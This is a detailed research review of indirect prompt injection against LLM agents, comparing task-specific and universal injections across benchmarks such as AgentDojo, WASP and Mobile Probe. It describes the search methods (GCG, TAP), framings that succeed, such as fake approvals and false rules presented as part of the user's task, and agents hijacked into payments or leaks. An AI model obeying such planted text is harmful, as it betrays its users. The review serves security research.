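AgentDojo's injections did best near the end of a tool's output, but other results don't point to a simple rule about position. In *ToolHazard* (2026), injections succeeded more often when the agent met them at an earlier step of its task, which is a different measure from where they appear within a text. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) covers models that sort search results by relevance. The effect of placing the injection at the front or back of a passage depended on the model, the ranking method and the type of attack.

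The channel an attacker uses also matters. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports that agents resist injections better in some parts of their environment than in others. Lia and Dipta found that an agent failed 3.6% of the tasks it could normally complete when an instruction was planted in the body of an email, and 24.3% when it was planted in a text message. An attacker who knew this and could choose between the two would gain more from that choice than the name tests suggest they would gain from knowing the user's name.

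Uncertainty about order seems to be a much smaller obstacle. *ObliInjection* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2025) studied an attacker who controls one of 100 product reviews, 6 news articles or 10 retrieved passages. The attacker doesn't know how many other texts there are, what order they will come in, or the exact instruction given to the model. They do know the general task, such as summarising reviews, and in the experiments they also knew some details, such as the product's name or the time and place of the news event. The attacker tried to replace the model's answer with a short false statement, for example that a product is worthless. That is probably easier than getting an agent to make a bank transfer, because the model already has to produce text and needs no tools.

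The attack succeeded in 99.0% of trials on reviews, 98.7% on news and 99.6% on question answering, averaged over seven open models and many random orderings. Knowing the order in advance could therefore have raised any of these averages by at most 1.3 points. The attacker also lost little by not knowing the exact product, story or question, since the averages stayed above 96% on cases not used to prepare the text.

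Preparing for every possible order helped the attack, but it usually did well without this. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that prepared for a single arbitrary order, and it still averaged 90.8%, 85.3% and 91.0% on the three kinds of task when the order was random. It did fail badly in some cases, such as a drop from 99.6% to 40.4% for Qwen-2.5-7B on news, so preparing for many orders mainly made the attack more dependable across models.

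The quality of the search for an effective text mattered much more. When Wang and colleagues still prepared for many orders but used an older search method, the averages fell to 28.0%, 61.5% and 55.7%. Both methods had roughly the same amount of computing and the same information about the other texts, so the difference came from how well each used its computing.

Access to the model made a similar difference. Most of these tests used small open models whose weights the attacker could study. Against GPT-4o, whose weights are secret, a text prepared on five open models succeeded 24.0% of the time. When the attacker could also query GPT-4o and see the probabilities of its most likely tokens, the rate rose to 95.2%, though this took about 120,000 queries. The attacker learned more about how the model responds, but nothing more about the user or the other texts.

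## Do injections written for one known task beat injections written for any task?

Injections written for one known task don't always beat injections written for any task. Hofer and colleagues compared the two directly in 2026. Knowing the user's task made almost no difference to the attack success rate when a strong language model wrote the injections, but task-specific injections succeeded several times as often when a weaker model wrote them. In an earlier experiment with handwritten injections on web pages, the attacker who knew the task also did better. Knowing the task seems to help most when the attacker isn't very good at writing injections.

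### The first universal injections

Most prompt injections of 2022 and 2023 were handwritten. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, pointed out that these become much less effective when the user's instructions change. Someone who hides text in a PDF, for example, can't tell whether the reader will ask for a summary or a keyword search.

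Liu and colleagues adapted greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a jailbreaking method that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG uses a model's weights to find small changes to a string of tokens that make a chosen output more likely. A jailbreaker can tune the string to one known request, but Liu and colleagues tuned theirs on several examples at once so that it would also work on instructions they hadn't seen.

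They tested the method on Llama2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, with seven kinds of user task, such as correcting grammar and detecting spam. Injections tuned on only five examples succeeded about half the time on average, while the older attacks they tested were ineffective. The attacker knew nothing about the user's request but had the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. The attack was also easier than hijacking an agent, since the model only had to write certain text, not call tools.

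Some of these attacks aimed for answers that fitted the user's request, even though the attacker didn't know what it was. For example, the model's answer might be that it couldn't summarise an article until the user sent more private information. The injection can leave out the details of the request because the model can fill them in from its input. Hofer and colleagues partly explain the success of universal injections on agents in the same way. The agent's input already contains the format for calling tools and much of the information the attack needs, so the injection only has to get the agent to use them.

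Later methods don't need the weights. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a small 1.5-billion-parameter model to write universal injections that can also attack tasks and models it wasn't trained on. Such work shows that universal injections can succeed, but it doesn't measure how much better the same attacker would do if they knew the task.

### How the direct comparison worked

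Hofer and colleagues took five user tasks and four attacker goals from each of AgentDojo's four workplaces, which made 80 pairs of task and goal. They searched for injections with GCG and with tree of attacks with pruning (TAP), in which one language model writes candidate injections, a second scores the agent's response to each, and the search keeps revising the best ones. TAP worked much better, although it can only query the agent and has no access to its weights. GCG's gradients helped little, since a version that swapped tokens at random did about as well.

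The tailored attacker ran four searches for each of the 80 pairs. The universal attacker ran four searches in total, each of which had to find one injection that worked across 18 practice pairs. The practice pairs came from Workspace, Banking and Slack, and the researchers held out Travel to test the injections in an unfamiliar domain. Each universal injection was a reusable text with a slot for the attacker's goal. The researchers ran every injection six times on each pair it was meant for, for a total of 1,920 attacked runs per attacker.

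The universal injections were tested partly on user tasks that the attacker had already practised on. *Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents* (Hofer, 2025), the thesis behind the paper, lists the tasks, and all 18 practice pairs are also among the 80 test pairs. The attacker had practised on the user task in 36 of the 80, though not always with the same attacker goal. The user task was new to the attacker in the other 44 pairs, 20 of which were in Travel.

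### A tie for the strong attacker

The researchers ran TAP with two different models writing the injections: GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini.

| Model under attack | Model writing the injections | ASR, task-specific | ASR, universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 2.8% | 0.4% |

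When GPT-5 wrote the injections, tailored and universal ones did about equally well against both targets. Against GPT-5, they differed by about four runs out of 1,920. Universal injections led there in Success@4, 30% to about 14%, but that lead comes from only four injections. GCG's tailored and universal injections also did about equally well on Qwen3-4B, at 23.0% and 24.1%.

The overlap between practice and test pairs probably doesn't explain the tie. Against GPT-5, the universal injections did at least as well on new combinations of task and goal as on the practised ones, as long as the new combinations came from the same three workplaces. Against Qwen3-4B, the injections were only slightly less successful even in Travel.

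The workplace affected success far more than knowing the task did. On Qwen3-4B, tailored TAP injections succeeded about 67% of the time in Slack, the most vulnerable workplace. Even a plain statement of the attacker's goal, with no search, succeeded about 25% of the time in Slack and 20% in Banking, but almost never in Workspace or Travel.

Knowing the task also helped on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, where Hofer found that tailored GCG injections beat universal ones in all four workplaces. The researchers never ran TAP on Gemma, so it isn't clear whether that better search would have closed the gap.

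An attacker who knows the task could always use the universal injection, so the ties show only that these searches did no better by knowing the task, and a better search still might. Almost every search against GPT-5 used its whole budget, and Hofer thinks larger searches could do better against models this resistant.

### Why the weaker attacker needed the task more

Using GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5 to write the injections lowered the tailored attacker's success rate on Qwen3-4B by 8 percentage points and the universal attacker's by 34.5. GPT-5-mini with knowledge of the task came fairly close to GPT-5 without it, at 36.6% against 45.2%. An attacker can therefore partly make up for a lack of skill by learning the task.

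Hofer and colleagues attribute this to universal injections being harder to find. A tailored injection only has to work for one case, which the attacker can see, while a universal injection has to work for tasks as different as a bank payment and a calendar entry. The weaker model tended to produce texts that worked for individual tasks but not for others.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the universal rate averages only four injections. One injection that worked 43% of the time and three that never worked would also average 10.7%. Single injections can matter a lot in this experiment. Hofer describes a universal injection, the first candidate the search tried, that succeeded on Qwen3-4B 56.9% of the time.

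GPT-5-mini's safety training may also have held it back. Even after the researchers reworded its instructions to discourage refusals, about 23% of its tailored searches ended with an empty injection or a refusal. Sometimes it warned the target that it was under attack. Hofer adds that longer searches run into more refusals, which would hurt universal searches more because they took longer. A human attacker wouldn't have this problem, so the apparent difference in skill may partly reflect GPT-5-mini's unwillingness to write attacks.

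The thesis and the later paper also disagree about which model wrote the universal injections that succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B. The thesis names GPT-5-mini, while the paper names GPT-5 and reports 10.7% for GPT-5-mini. The paper is more likely to be right, since it set out to compare the two models as injection writers. If the thesis is right, the 26-point gap on Qwen3-4B disappears, and the only remaining evidence that weak attackers need to know the task is the difference between 2.8% and 0.4% on GPT-5.

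The thesis also reported that universal attacks, with an ASR of 5.8%, beat tailored ones on GPT-5. Hofer attributed this to the universal injections being written by GPT-5 and the tailored ones by GPT-5-mini. In the paper, where GPT-5 wrote both, the universal attacks' lead in ASR almost disappeared.

### An unfamiliar domain

Against GPT-5, the universal injections never succeeded in Travel, the workplace missing from their practice set. Travel makes up a quarter of the test, so their overall success rate of 4.7% means about 6.3% in the other three workplaces. Against Qwen3-4B, the injections worked well in Travel too. Hofer reports an average success rate of 21.4% in Travel across the two models, and since the rate against GPT-5 was zero, the rate against Qwen3-4B must have been about 43%.

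This suggests that against a more resistant model, an attacker may need to know what kind of work the agent does, but not the user's specific request. Hofer suspects that the injections for GPT-5 had come to depend on wording, tools or context specific to the three practised workplaces. If so, the tie on GPT-5 is between an attacker who knows the task and one who knows the domain, and an attacker who knew neither would do worse than both.

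The zero may simply mean that GPT-5 is harder to get to carry out travel goals, whoever writes the injection. It should therefore be compared with the results of tailored injections in Travel, not with those of universal injections in other domains. Success rates against GPT-5 are also so low that a zero from four injections isn't very surprising. The result is a reason to test more domains, but it's weak evidence about how much domain knowledge helps.

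### Tailored injections carry over less well to other models

An attacker who can't practise on the target model might even do better without tailoring the injection to a known task. Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them, unchanged, on seven other models, using 20 task pairs.

| Model under attack | ASR, task-specific | ASR, universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in the search) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
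| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |

On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both kinds of injection succeeded less than 2% of the time. On the other four new models, the universal injections did better, although the difference was tiny on Qwen3-235B-Thinking. An injection tuned to one task on one model may depend on quirks of that combination, whereas an injection that has to work on 18 pairs can't depend on them as much.

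The tailored injections' success rate drops steeply partly because the researchers kept only injections that had succeeded at least once on Qwen3-4B, which inflates the rate on that model. The universal injections' lead on the other models is harder to dismiss, but it comes from a few injections and a search method that works poorly on agents.

### Overriding the task or working within it

Hofer and colleagues read the successful TAP injections and found two broad kinds. Coercive injections claim authority over the agent and tell it to drop what it is doing. Exploitative injections present the attacker's action as part of the user's task, or as a step required before the task can continue.

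Coercive injections were enough for Qwen3-4B, and the search often found one on its first attempt. GPT-5 mostly continued the user's task without following them. The injections that worked on GPT-5 were exploitative. In one case, the injection looked like ordinary payment details in a bill the agent was reading. GPT-5's response flagged the account number as odd and requested confirmation, but still included the attacker's details in its plan.

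The two attackers tied, although an attacker who knows the task should have a clear advantage if only injections that fit the task work on GPT-5. Perhaps a universal injection can fit many tasks loosely. For example, a claim that some step has to come first could suit many requests, especially within one kind of workplace. This explanation would be consistent with the failure in Travel, but Hofer and colleagues didn't test it. The only universal injection against GPT-5 that they print in full was coercive, and it failed completely after a search that took 5.2 hours and 7,665 requests.

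An attacker can also fit an injection to the document around it without knowing the user's request. Hofer gives an example from Slack that worked on GPT-5 every time. The agent found the injection in a web page, and the injection imitated the kind of technical message that web servers send. The attacker knew the text would be in a web page, whatever the user had asked. Some of the success of tailored injections may therefore come from information that a universal attacker could also have used.

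The distinction comes from reading examples, so it doesn't show how often each kind succeeds. Success is also harder to judge with GPT-5, which often responded to an injection by asking for more details, even when the injection told it not to. AgentDojo counts that as a failed attack, but Hofer considers some of these injections to have technically worked, because the model was trying to follow them.

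### Naming the user's task on a web page

The clearest evidence that knowing the task helps comes from a simpler experiment. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) tested agents on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The attacker could post on these sites like any other user but couldn't change the rest of the page. In each injection, the attacker told the agent that it had to do something harmful to finish the user's task. One version named the task and the other mentioned it only in general terms, but the rest of the text was nearly the same.

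Evtimov and colleagues counted how often each agent achieved the attacker's goal. They also had GPT-4o judge how often each agent was diverted, meaning it left the user's task to follow the injection, whether or not it achieved the attacker's goal. Both agents' system prompts warned them against obeying instructions in web pages. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the 84 test cases.

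| Agent | Outcome | Injection names the task | Injection is generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Diverted | 19 (22.6%) | 6 (7.1%) |
| GPT-4o | Attacker goal achieved | 1 (1.2%) | 1 (1.2%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Diverted | 42 (50.0%) | 27 (32.1%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Attacker goal achieved | 3 (3.6%) | 0 (0.0%) |

Injections that named the task diverted GPT-4o 15.5 percentage points more often than those that didn't, and Claude 17.9 points more often. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The number of completed attacks was the same for GPT-4o and differed by three cases for Claude, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

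So few attacks reached their goal because the agents of early 2025 often started on the attacker's task and then clicked on the wrong thing or drifted back to the user's task. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". Agents are now much more capable, so a diverted agent would probably be more likely to complete the attacker's task. But newer models are also harder to divert with blunt demands. Lia and Dipta found that AgentDojo's standard attack failed in every run on three recent models. It's therefore hard to say whether the advantage from naming the user's task has grown or shrunk.

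The *WASP* result and the tie that Hofer and colleagues found are compatible, since knowing the task may help less when a strong model writes the injections and can revise any that fail. In *WASP*, neither attacker revised the wording in response to what the agent did, and the informed attacker did better by adding the name of the task. With TAP, a strong model could make such revisions, and its universal injections worked as well as its tailored ones. The weaker writer gained a lot from knowing the task, which fits this explanation. But the two experiments used different agents, attacks and measures of success, so the explanation is only plausible.

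### What winning attacks had in common

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes AgentBeats Security Arena, a competition held in March and April 2026 that shows how much successful attacks on different tasks resemble each other. Teams submitted automated attackers and defenders that all ran on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In each scenario, the defender had a job, such as reviewing expenses or sorting support tickets, and the attacker controlled part of the material the defender read.

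Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, the organisers' account of the results, groups 1,433 winning attacks into ten clusters by style of argument. Four of the clusters contained 664 of the attacks (46%), which together succeeded in 14 of the 21 scenarios. One common approach, pretending that somebody had already approved the request, worked on both an agent that handled expense claims and one that reordered industrial supplies.

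The title overstates this finding. The other six clusters each stayed largely within a single scenario, so many winning attacks didn't generalise. More importantly, the attackers knew about the task, because the competition software gave them each scenario's objective and feedback from earlier rounds. A fake approval for an expense claim also uses different details from one for a delivery of machine parts. The clusters suggest that an attacker can reuse the general argument, but not that it would work without details from the task.

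About 9% of the winning attacks had a nearly identical version that failed, often seemingly because of a single word or clause. But a model can respond differently to the same text, so chance alone may explain some of these failures. When Jain and colleagues replayed winning sequences from a separate experiment, unchanged, against the same models, the sequences succeeded again in only 67% of trials.

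The competition also included a small comparison of specialised and general attackers. Teams practised on ten public scenarios before the organisers scored them on 21 new ones. According to Lambda, one team's attacker identified the scenario and then used a method built for it. That team fell at least 13 places on the new scenarios. Another team used one general set of approaches everywhere and rose at least 13 places. Two teams are a tiny sample, and they differed in other ways too. The specialised attacker failed because it had prepared for the wrong tasks, so its result is weak evidence about an attacker who prepares for the right one.

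### The missing test on newer models

There seems to be no published comparison of tailored and universal injections on models from late 2026. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Qwen3-4B was a very small model even then. Qwen3-4B followed crude commands that work for any task, so knowing the task could make little difference. GPT-5 followed injections so rarely that a real gap between the two kinds would be hard to detect.

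Attacks on current models still succeed often enough for a better test. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted only 66% of attacks when the attacker could use the full query budget. An experiment that gave such an attacker the user's task in half the cases and withheld it in the other half would have far more successes to compare than the GPT-5 experiment did.

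## Why would it matter whether an injection fits the user's task?

An injection that looks like part of the agent's work may be harder to reject, because the agent can't ignore everything it reads. Hofer and colleagues found some evidence of this in GPT-5, which mostly ignored commands to drop the user's task but sometimes followed injections that passed as part of it. One explanation is that agents decide whether to act on something by judging whether it is relevant to the task. If so, knowing the task would help an attacker write an injection that seems relevant.

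This explanation has three parts, and each makes a prediction:

1. Users rarely spell out everything, so an agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds in files and web pages, and judges which ones are relevant. If that judgement is imperfect, agents that use helpful instructions will also follow some irrelevant ones.
2. Developers train models to resist obvious attempts to take them over, which makes unrelated commands stand out. Blunt commands should therefore do worse than subtler injections on recent models, though not necessarily on older ones.
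3. Text that looks like part of the work is harder to tell from a genuine instruction. For the same attacker goal, success should rise as the injection comes to resemble the task, and fall if obeying it would visibly spoil the task.

### Helpful instructions and distractors

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested whether agents can tell relevant instructions from irrelevant ones. They took 89 command-line tasks, such as recovering a damaged database, and moved necessary details from each request into a cue where the agent would probably look, such as a comment in a file. They also placed a distractor beside the cue. The distractor was a harmless but unnecessary instruction, such as to record the operating system's version. A good agent follows the cue and ignores the distractor.

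Cue use is how often an agent completed the task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks it could do when given the full request. Distraction resistance is how often it ignored a distractor it had seen. The overall score multiplies the two:

task alignment = cue use × distraction resistance

| Agent's model | Cue use | Distraction resistance | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 27% | 23% |
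| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 72% | 52% | 37% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 66% | 50% | 33% |

Nine of the ten models tested followed the distractor at least 48% of the time. They usually didn't abandon the user's task to do so, and often followed both instructions. GPT-5.5 used the cue and ignored the distractor in only 16% of runs, less than the 23% expected if the two were independent. Eight other models showed the same pattern. This suggests that models were more likely to follow the distractor when they used the cue, although the two percentages cover slightly different sets of tasks.

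The exception, Claude Opus 4.7, shows that an agent can use what it reads without obeying all of it. In one example from Mavali and colleagues, it followed the cue but ignored the distractor, explaining that the distractor hadn't come from the user. The cue hadn't either, so relevance probably played a part too.

Real attackers would probably succeed less often than these distractors did, because an agent that does harmless record-keeping when asked may still refuse to send out private files.

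### Do blunt commands stand out?

The evidence that blunt commands stand out is mixed. They seem to have worked well on older models. Rashidi (2026) tried several framings on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*. Injections that claimed authority succeeded in 12 of 20 scenarios and neutral ones in 5, although the difference could be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the authoritative version, partly because it called fewer tools and so often didn't encounter the injection. Rashidi didn't try the other framings on it, so the experiment can't show whether neutral injections work better than authoritative ones on newer models.

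Better evidence comes from Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks that sought a fixed outcome with attacks that sought something close to a legitimate answer. With three attempts per case, the fixed-outcome attacks succeeded against this model in 3.2% of cases, attacks that sought a plausible but incorrect answer in 36.7%, and attacks that sought a harmful variation on a legitimate answer in 18.4%. The model's training evidently protected it much better against the fixed-outcome attacks than against the others.

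*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that produce industrial documents, such as customs classifications and inspection reports. Injections that tried to override the model's instructions succeeded 36% to 58% of the time, depending on the type of document, compared with 74% to 97% for those that supplied false content. However, getting a false figure into a document may be an easier goal.

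Training has made blunt commands less reliable, but some recent models still follow them quite often. In *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection*, a standard attack that openly tells the agent to disregard its task had average success rates of 27% to 50% across two benchmarks and three models, including GPT-5.4-mini, even though the agents had simple prompt-based defences. One of the benchmarks, Agent Security Bench, is known to inflate success rates because it offers the attacker's tool at every stage of the agent's work. The other doesn't do this and warns agents about injections, yet the attack succeeded 38% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini.

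### Looking like part of the work

In the most direct test of resemblance, a second experiment by Mavali and colleagues, each distractor had three versions with the same goal. One version was unrelated to the task, one matched the surrounding workspace, such as the kind of project the files belonged to, and one matched the task itself. MiniMax-M2.7 followed the unrelated version about 12% of the time, the workspace version 32% and the task version 50%. Qwen-3.6-35B showed the same trend.

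Of those 38 percentage points, 20 came from matching the workspace and only 18 from matching the task. An attacker who contributes a file to a software project knows what the project is about, even without knowing what the user will ask.

Agents also followed a distractor 9 to 19 points more often when it appeared beside a useful cue than when it appeared alone, perhaps because the useful cue made the text around it seem trustworthy. An attacker who doesn't know the task could still get this benefit by luck.

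The three versions may also have differed in tone. In the one example Mavali and colleagues print, the unconnected version appeals to a policy, while the other two offer help with the work. The experiment covered only two models, both with public weights. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 94% of distractors in the main test, which used the version that matched the task, so matching the task can't have had much effect on that model.

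Gong and colleagues varied the attacker's goal instead. If a user asks for a workshop announcement, an attacker might want the agent to print something unrelated, or to write a normal announcement with the wrong starting time. Across seven models and ten sets of language tasks, attacks designed to produce a plausible but incorrect answer succeeded 9.3 to 35.8 points more often than the fixed attacks. For harmful variations, the advantage was 1.7 to 17.3 points.

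These results show that some goals are easier to achieve than others, but they don't help an attacker who wants a bank transfer rather than a wrong starting time. The model that wrote the attacks also had the user's request, the surrounding text and a correct answer, so we can't attribute the advantage to resemblance alone.

### An attacker with one attempt

*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* describes SAVOR, a method for an attacker who sees the user's instruction but gets only one attempt. One language model derives general strategies from the successes and failures of earlier attacks, and another uses those strategies to write an injection for each new case. The researchers tested SAVOR on Agent Security Bench and on OpenClaw-IPI, their own benchmark, which runs the tools and checks what they did.

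| Model under attack | Agent Security Bench: standard attack | Agent Security Bench: SAVOR | OpenClaw-IPI: standard attack | OpenClaw-IPI: SAVOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 80.3% | 41.7% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 28.3% | 57.8% | 26.7% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47.0% | 56.5% | 38.3% | 49.2% |

SAVOR also beat the strongest of seven rival attacks in all six comparisons, by 2.5 to 11.8 points. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers advise treating the 2.5-point lead as a tie.

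SAVOR adapts each injection to the user's task, but it also learns from earlier attacks and avoids the standard attack's blunt commands. Any of these differences could explain its large lead over the standard attack, so the lead doesn't measure the value of knowing the task.

The researchers illustrate the role of the task with two pairs of examples. The model, defence and attacker goal were the same within each pair. The standard injection told the agent to set its task aside, and the model identified it as an attack. SAVOR's injection presented the same action as part of the user's task, and the agent carried it out while continuing with that task.

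The researchers warn that these examples don't show how often this happens, or that tying an injection to the task is enough to make it succeed. They chose pairs in which SAVOR succeeded and the standard attack failed. In one pair, the user had also asked the agent to make a record much like the one the attacker wanted, which gave the agent an unusually good reason to comply.

### Attacks that spoil the user's task

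If agents judge instructions by their relevance to the task, they should be especially wary of ones that would make the task fail. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that operate phone apps. Its 83 cases include 27 confidentiality attacks, which aim to steal private data, and 28 integrity attacks, which aim for an unauthorised change or message. The researchers chose goals for both types that wouldn't interfere with the user's task. The other 28 cases are availability attacks, which aim to make the task fail.

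| Agent | Availability attacks | Confidentiality attacks | Integrity attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.0% | 88.9% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with UI-Ins-7B | 81.0% | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 81.0% | 85.2% | 89.3% |

Availability attacks succeeded least often on all three agents. Jin and colleagues suggest that agents resist instructions that contradict the user's request, but have less reason to resist an extra action alongside it. The gap between integrity and availability attacks was about 17 percentage points on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8 on the other two agents. With 28 cases of each type, those gaps amount to only about five cases and two cases. The attacks' goals also differed in ways other than whether they spoiled the user's task, so this is weak evidence for their explanation.

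The true gap may be larger, however. When the injection was ordinary text in an app, an availability attack counted as successful if the user's task failed. GUI-Owl completed only 26.5% of the tasks without an attack, so some of the tasks counted as successful attacks may have failed anyway. The attacker could also try up to 15 times per case, which probably helped most with the harder goals.

Agents may resist an injection only when it visibly conflicts with the user's task. A wrong starting time spoils a workshop announcement, yet Gong and colleagues found that attacks of this kind improved more on the fixed attacks than harmful attacks did. The harmful attacks may have done worse because of the models' safety training. Still, an error that spoils the task can evidently get through if the answer looks normal.

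### Knowing, resembling and not conflicting

These experiments involve three things that are easy to confuse: whether the attacker knows the user's task, whether the injection's text resembles that task, and whether the injection conflicts with it. There is no conflict if the agent can obey the injection and still do what the user asked.

An injection can resemble the user's task and be compatible with it even if the attacker doesn't know the task. In the inbox example, the attacker can still write an email that looks like ordinary office business, and forwarding a document doesn't stop the agent from summarising the inbox. An attacker who does know the task can still write a crude command that doesn't use that knowledge.

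*One Skill, Two Masters* (2026) shows that an injection can often succeed even when the attacker doesn't know the exact task. The attacker plants the injection in a skill, a package of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of work, and the attack is tested across different user requests. In every setup, one injection worked on average for more than 80% of the tasks associated with its skill. The agent often completed the user's task while also causing the harm, in up to 60.9% of cases on one benchmark.

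The studies differ in which of the three they vary:

| Comparison | Knowing the task | Resembling the task | Conflicting with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofer and colleagues, task-specific and universal injections | Varies | Left to the attacker | Not controlled |
| Mavali and colleagues, three versions of a distractor | Varies | Varies | Never |
| Gong and colleagues, fixed and near-legitimate outcomes | Varies | Varies | Varies |
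| Jin and colleagues, three types of goal | Always | Left to the attacker | Varies |
| SAVOR and the standard attack | Varies | Varies | Varies |

Hofer and colleagues come closest to isolating knowledge, and Jin and colleagues to isolating conflict. None of these studies isolates resemblance. Mavali and colleagues come closest, since they kept the goal fixed and ruled out conflict, but the versions that more closely resembled the task also took more knowledge to write.

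A better experiment would use two groups of writers, one that knows the user's task and one that knows only the workplace. Both would write injections for the same attacker goals, and judges who didn't know which group wrote each injection would rate how closely it resembled the task. If equally similar injections from the two groups succeeded equally often, knowing the task would help only by making it easier to write injections that resemble it. An attacker who found another way to write such injections wouldn't need to know the task.

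The same experiment could test conflict by pairing each attacker goal with some tasks it would spoil and others it wouldn't. For example, deleting a calendar entry interferes with preparing for that meeting but not with paying a bill. Placement, the number of attempts and the model would have to stay the same across these pairings. The experiment should also include a model as good at rejecting distractors as Claude Opus 4.7, because the effect of resemblance has so far been measured only on models that are easily distracted.

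## Can an attacker foresee the task without being told it?

An attacker can often roughly predict the task because most content has only a few normal uses. A supplier, for example, knows that agents read invoices to pay them, even without seeing the user's request. As the example with tasks A and B showed, an attacker who can predict the task gains little from being told it.

The attacker needs to predict only a decision that the request will involve, not the whole request. A user might ask an agent to pay this month's bills, check an invoice against an order, or work out how much the company owes a supplier. All three requests depend on the amount on the invoice, so a supplier who falsifies that amount doesn't need to know which one the user will make. An ordinary email is harder to plan for because the user might want to summarise, answer, file or delete it, and those tasks have few decisions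 in common.

### Distorting a decision instead of adding a task

*Beyond Instruction Override*, which Amazon researchers published in November 2026, tests this kind of attacker. Its 90 cases cover three simulated workplaces: 28 are set in a company's office software, 31 in an open-source software project, and 31 in an online marketplace where an agent settles disputes between buyers and sellers. The attacker takes part in the workplace and knows its public structure, but not the user's request, the system prompt or other people's private records.

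The attacker tries to make the agent do the user's task wrongly instead of giving it a new task. The researchers call this task tampering. In one case, the user asks the agent to resolve a dispute over a damaged item and base the refund on the platform's order record. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence includes a false claim meant to raise the refund to $1,074.99. The agent has to issue a refund anyway, so the attack only changes the amount.

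In another case, the attacker is the seller of a used camera, who will lose $2,799.99 if the agent approves a refund. The seller has not seen the request, but knows that the buyer has submitted test results, that the marketplace treats measurable defects differently from matters of opinion, and what the seller's own tests showed before shipping. The seller can therefore foresee that the agent will have to decide how much weight to give the buyer's measurements. Twelve attacks on that decision succeeded in 8 of 60 runs across five models.

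Knowing one's own side of a dispute is hard to separate from knowing the whole case, though. One of the camera attacks refers to an exact measurement from the buyer's tests, which isn't on the researchers' list of what the seller knows. A real seller might well see the buyer's evidence, but could not have seen it when writing a product listing months earlier.

### Direct requests and false claims

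The attacks in each case aim for the same harmful outcome but give the agent different reasons to produce it. Some just tell the agent what outcome to pursue, which is the closest match to the instruction overrides in older benchmarks. Others make a false claim, for example about the rules or about what has already happened. The researchers kept 1,343 attacks that use one reason and 90 that combine several.

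They ran all of these on two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5) and three from Chinese companies (GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2.5). With no defence, ASR averaged 17.0%, ranging from 11.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% on DeepSeek V3.1.

| What the planted text tries to change | ASR, all cases | ASR, 37 cases with every kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome to pursue (direct request) | 15.0% | 9.4% |
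| The rule for deciding | 21.2% | 15.0% |
| Which actions are available | 19.0% | 17.6% |
| What is currently true | 18.6% | 21.8% |
| What will happen after an action | 13.7% | 11.3% |
| What an observed value means | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| Several of these at once | 21.8% | 21.1% |

Three kinds of false claim had higher success rates than direct requests, but only the 6.2-point lead for false rules is clearly more than chance (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 10.4 points). Some kinds of attack made no sense in some cases, so the overall success rates are averages over different sets of cases. In the 37 cases that had every kind, direct requests had the lowest success rate. When the number of attempts was equal, three direct requests broke 24.8% of cases, while three attacks drawn from the other kinds broke 33.3%.

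In the office cases, however, direct requests succeeded more often (19.2%) than false rules (15.7%) or false claims about what is currently true (10.7%). This may be because the attacker there usually wanted to influence something the agent wrote, such as a promise in an email. Across all three workplaces, direct requests succeeded 22.9% of the time when the harm was in the agent's writing, but only 9.4% when it was in a specific action or value, such as a payment or a recipient. Agents may need less justification to include a suggested sentence than to change an amount.

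All these attacks, including the direct requests, distort the user's task. The benchmark therefore compares ways to justify a distortion, and can't show whether distorting a decision works better than adding an unrelated task.

### The attacker has to guess right

The 17% success rate assumes that the attacker has guessed correctly, because the researchers paired each attack with a user task that reaches the targeted decision. For a real attacker whose text the agent has read, the calculation has another factor:

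chance of success = chance that the user's task involves the targeted decision × chance that the attack then works

If a third of the requests that lead agents to read an invoice involved paying it, an attack that works on 17% of payment requests would succeed on about 6% of all the invoice requests. The benchmark doesn't measure how often users ask for payment, which would require records of what real users ask their agents to do.

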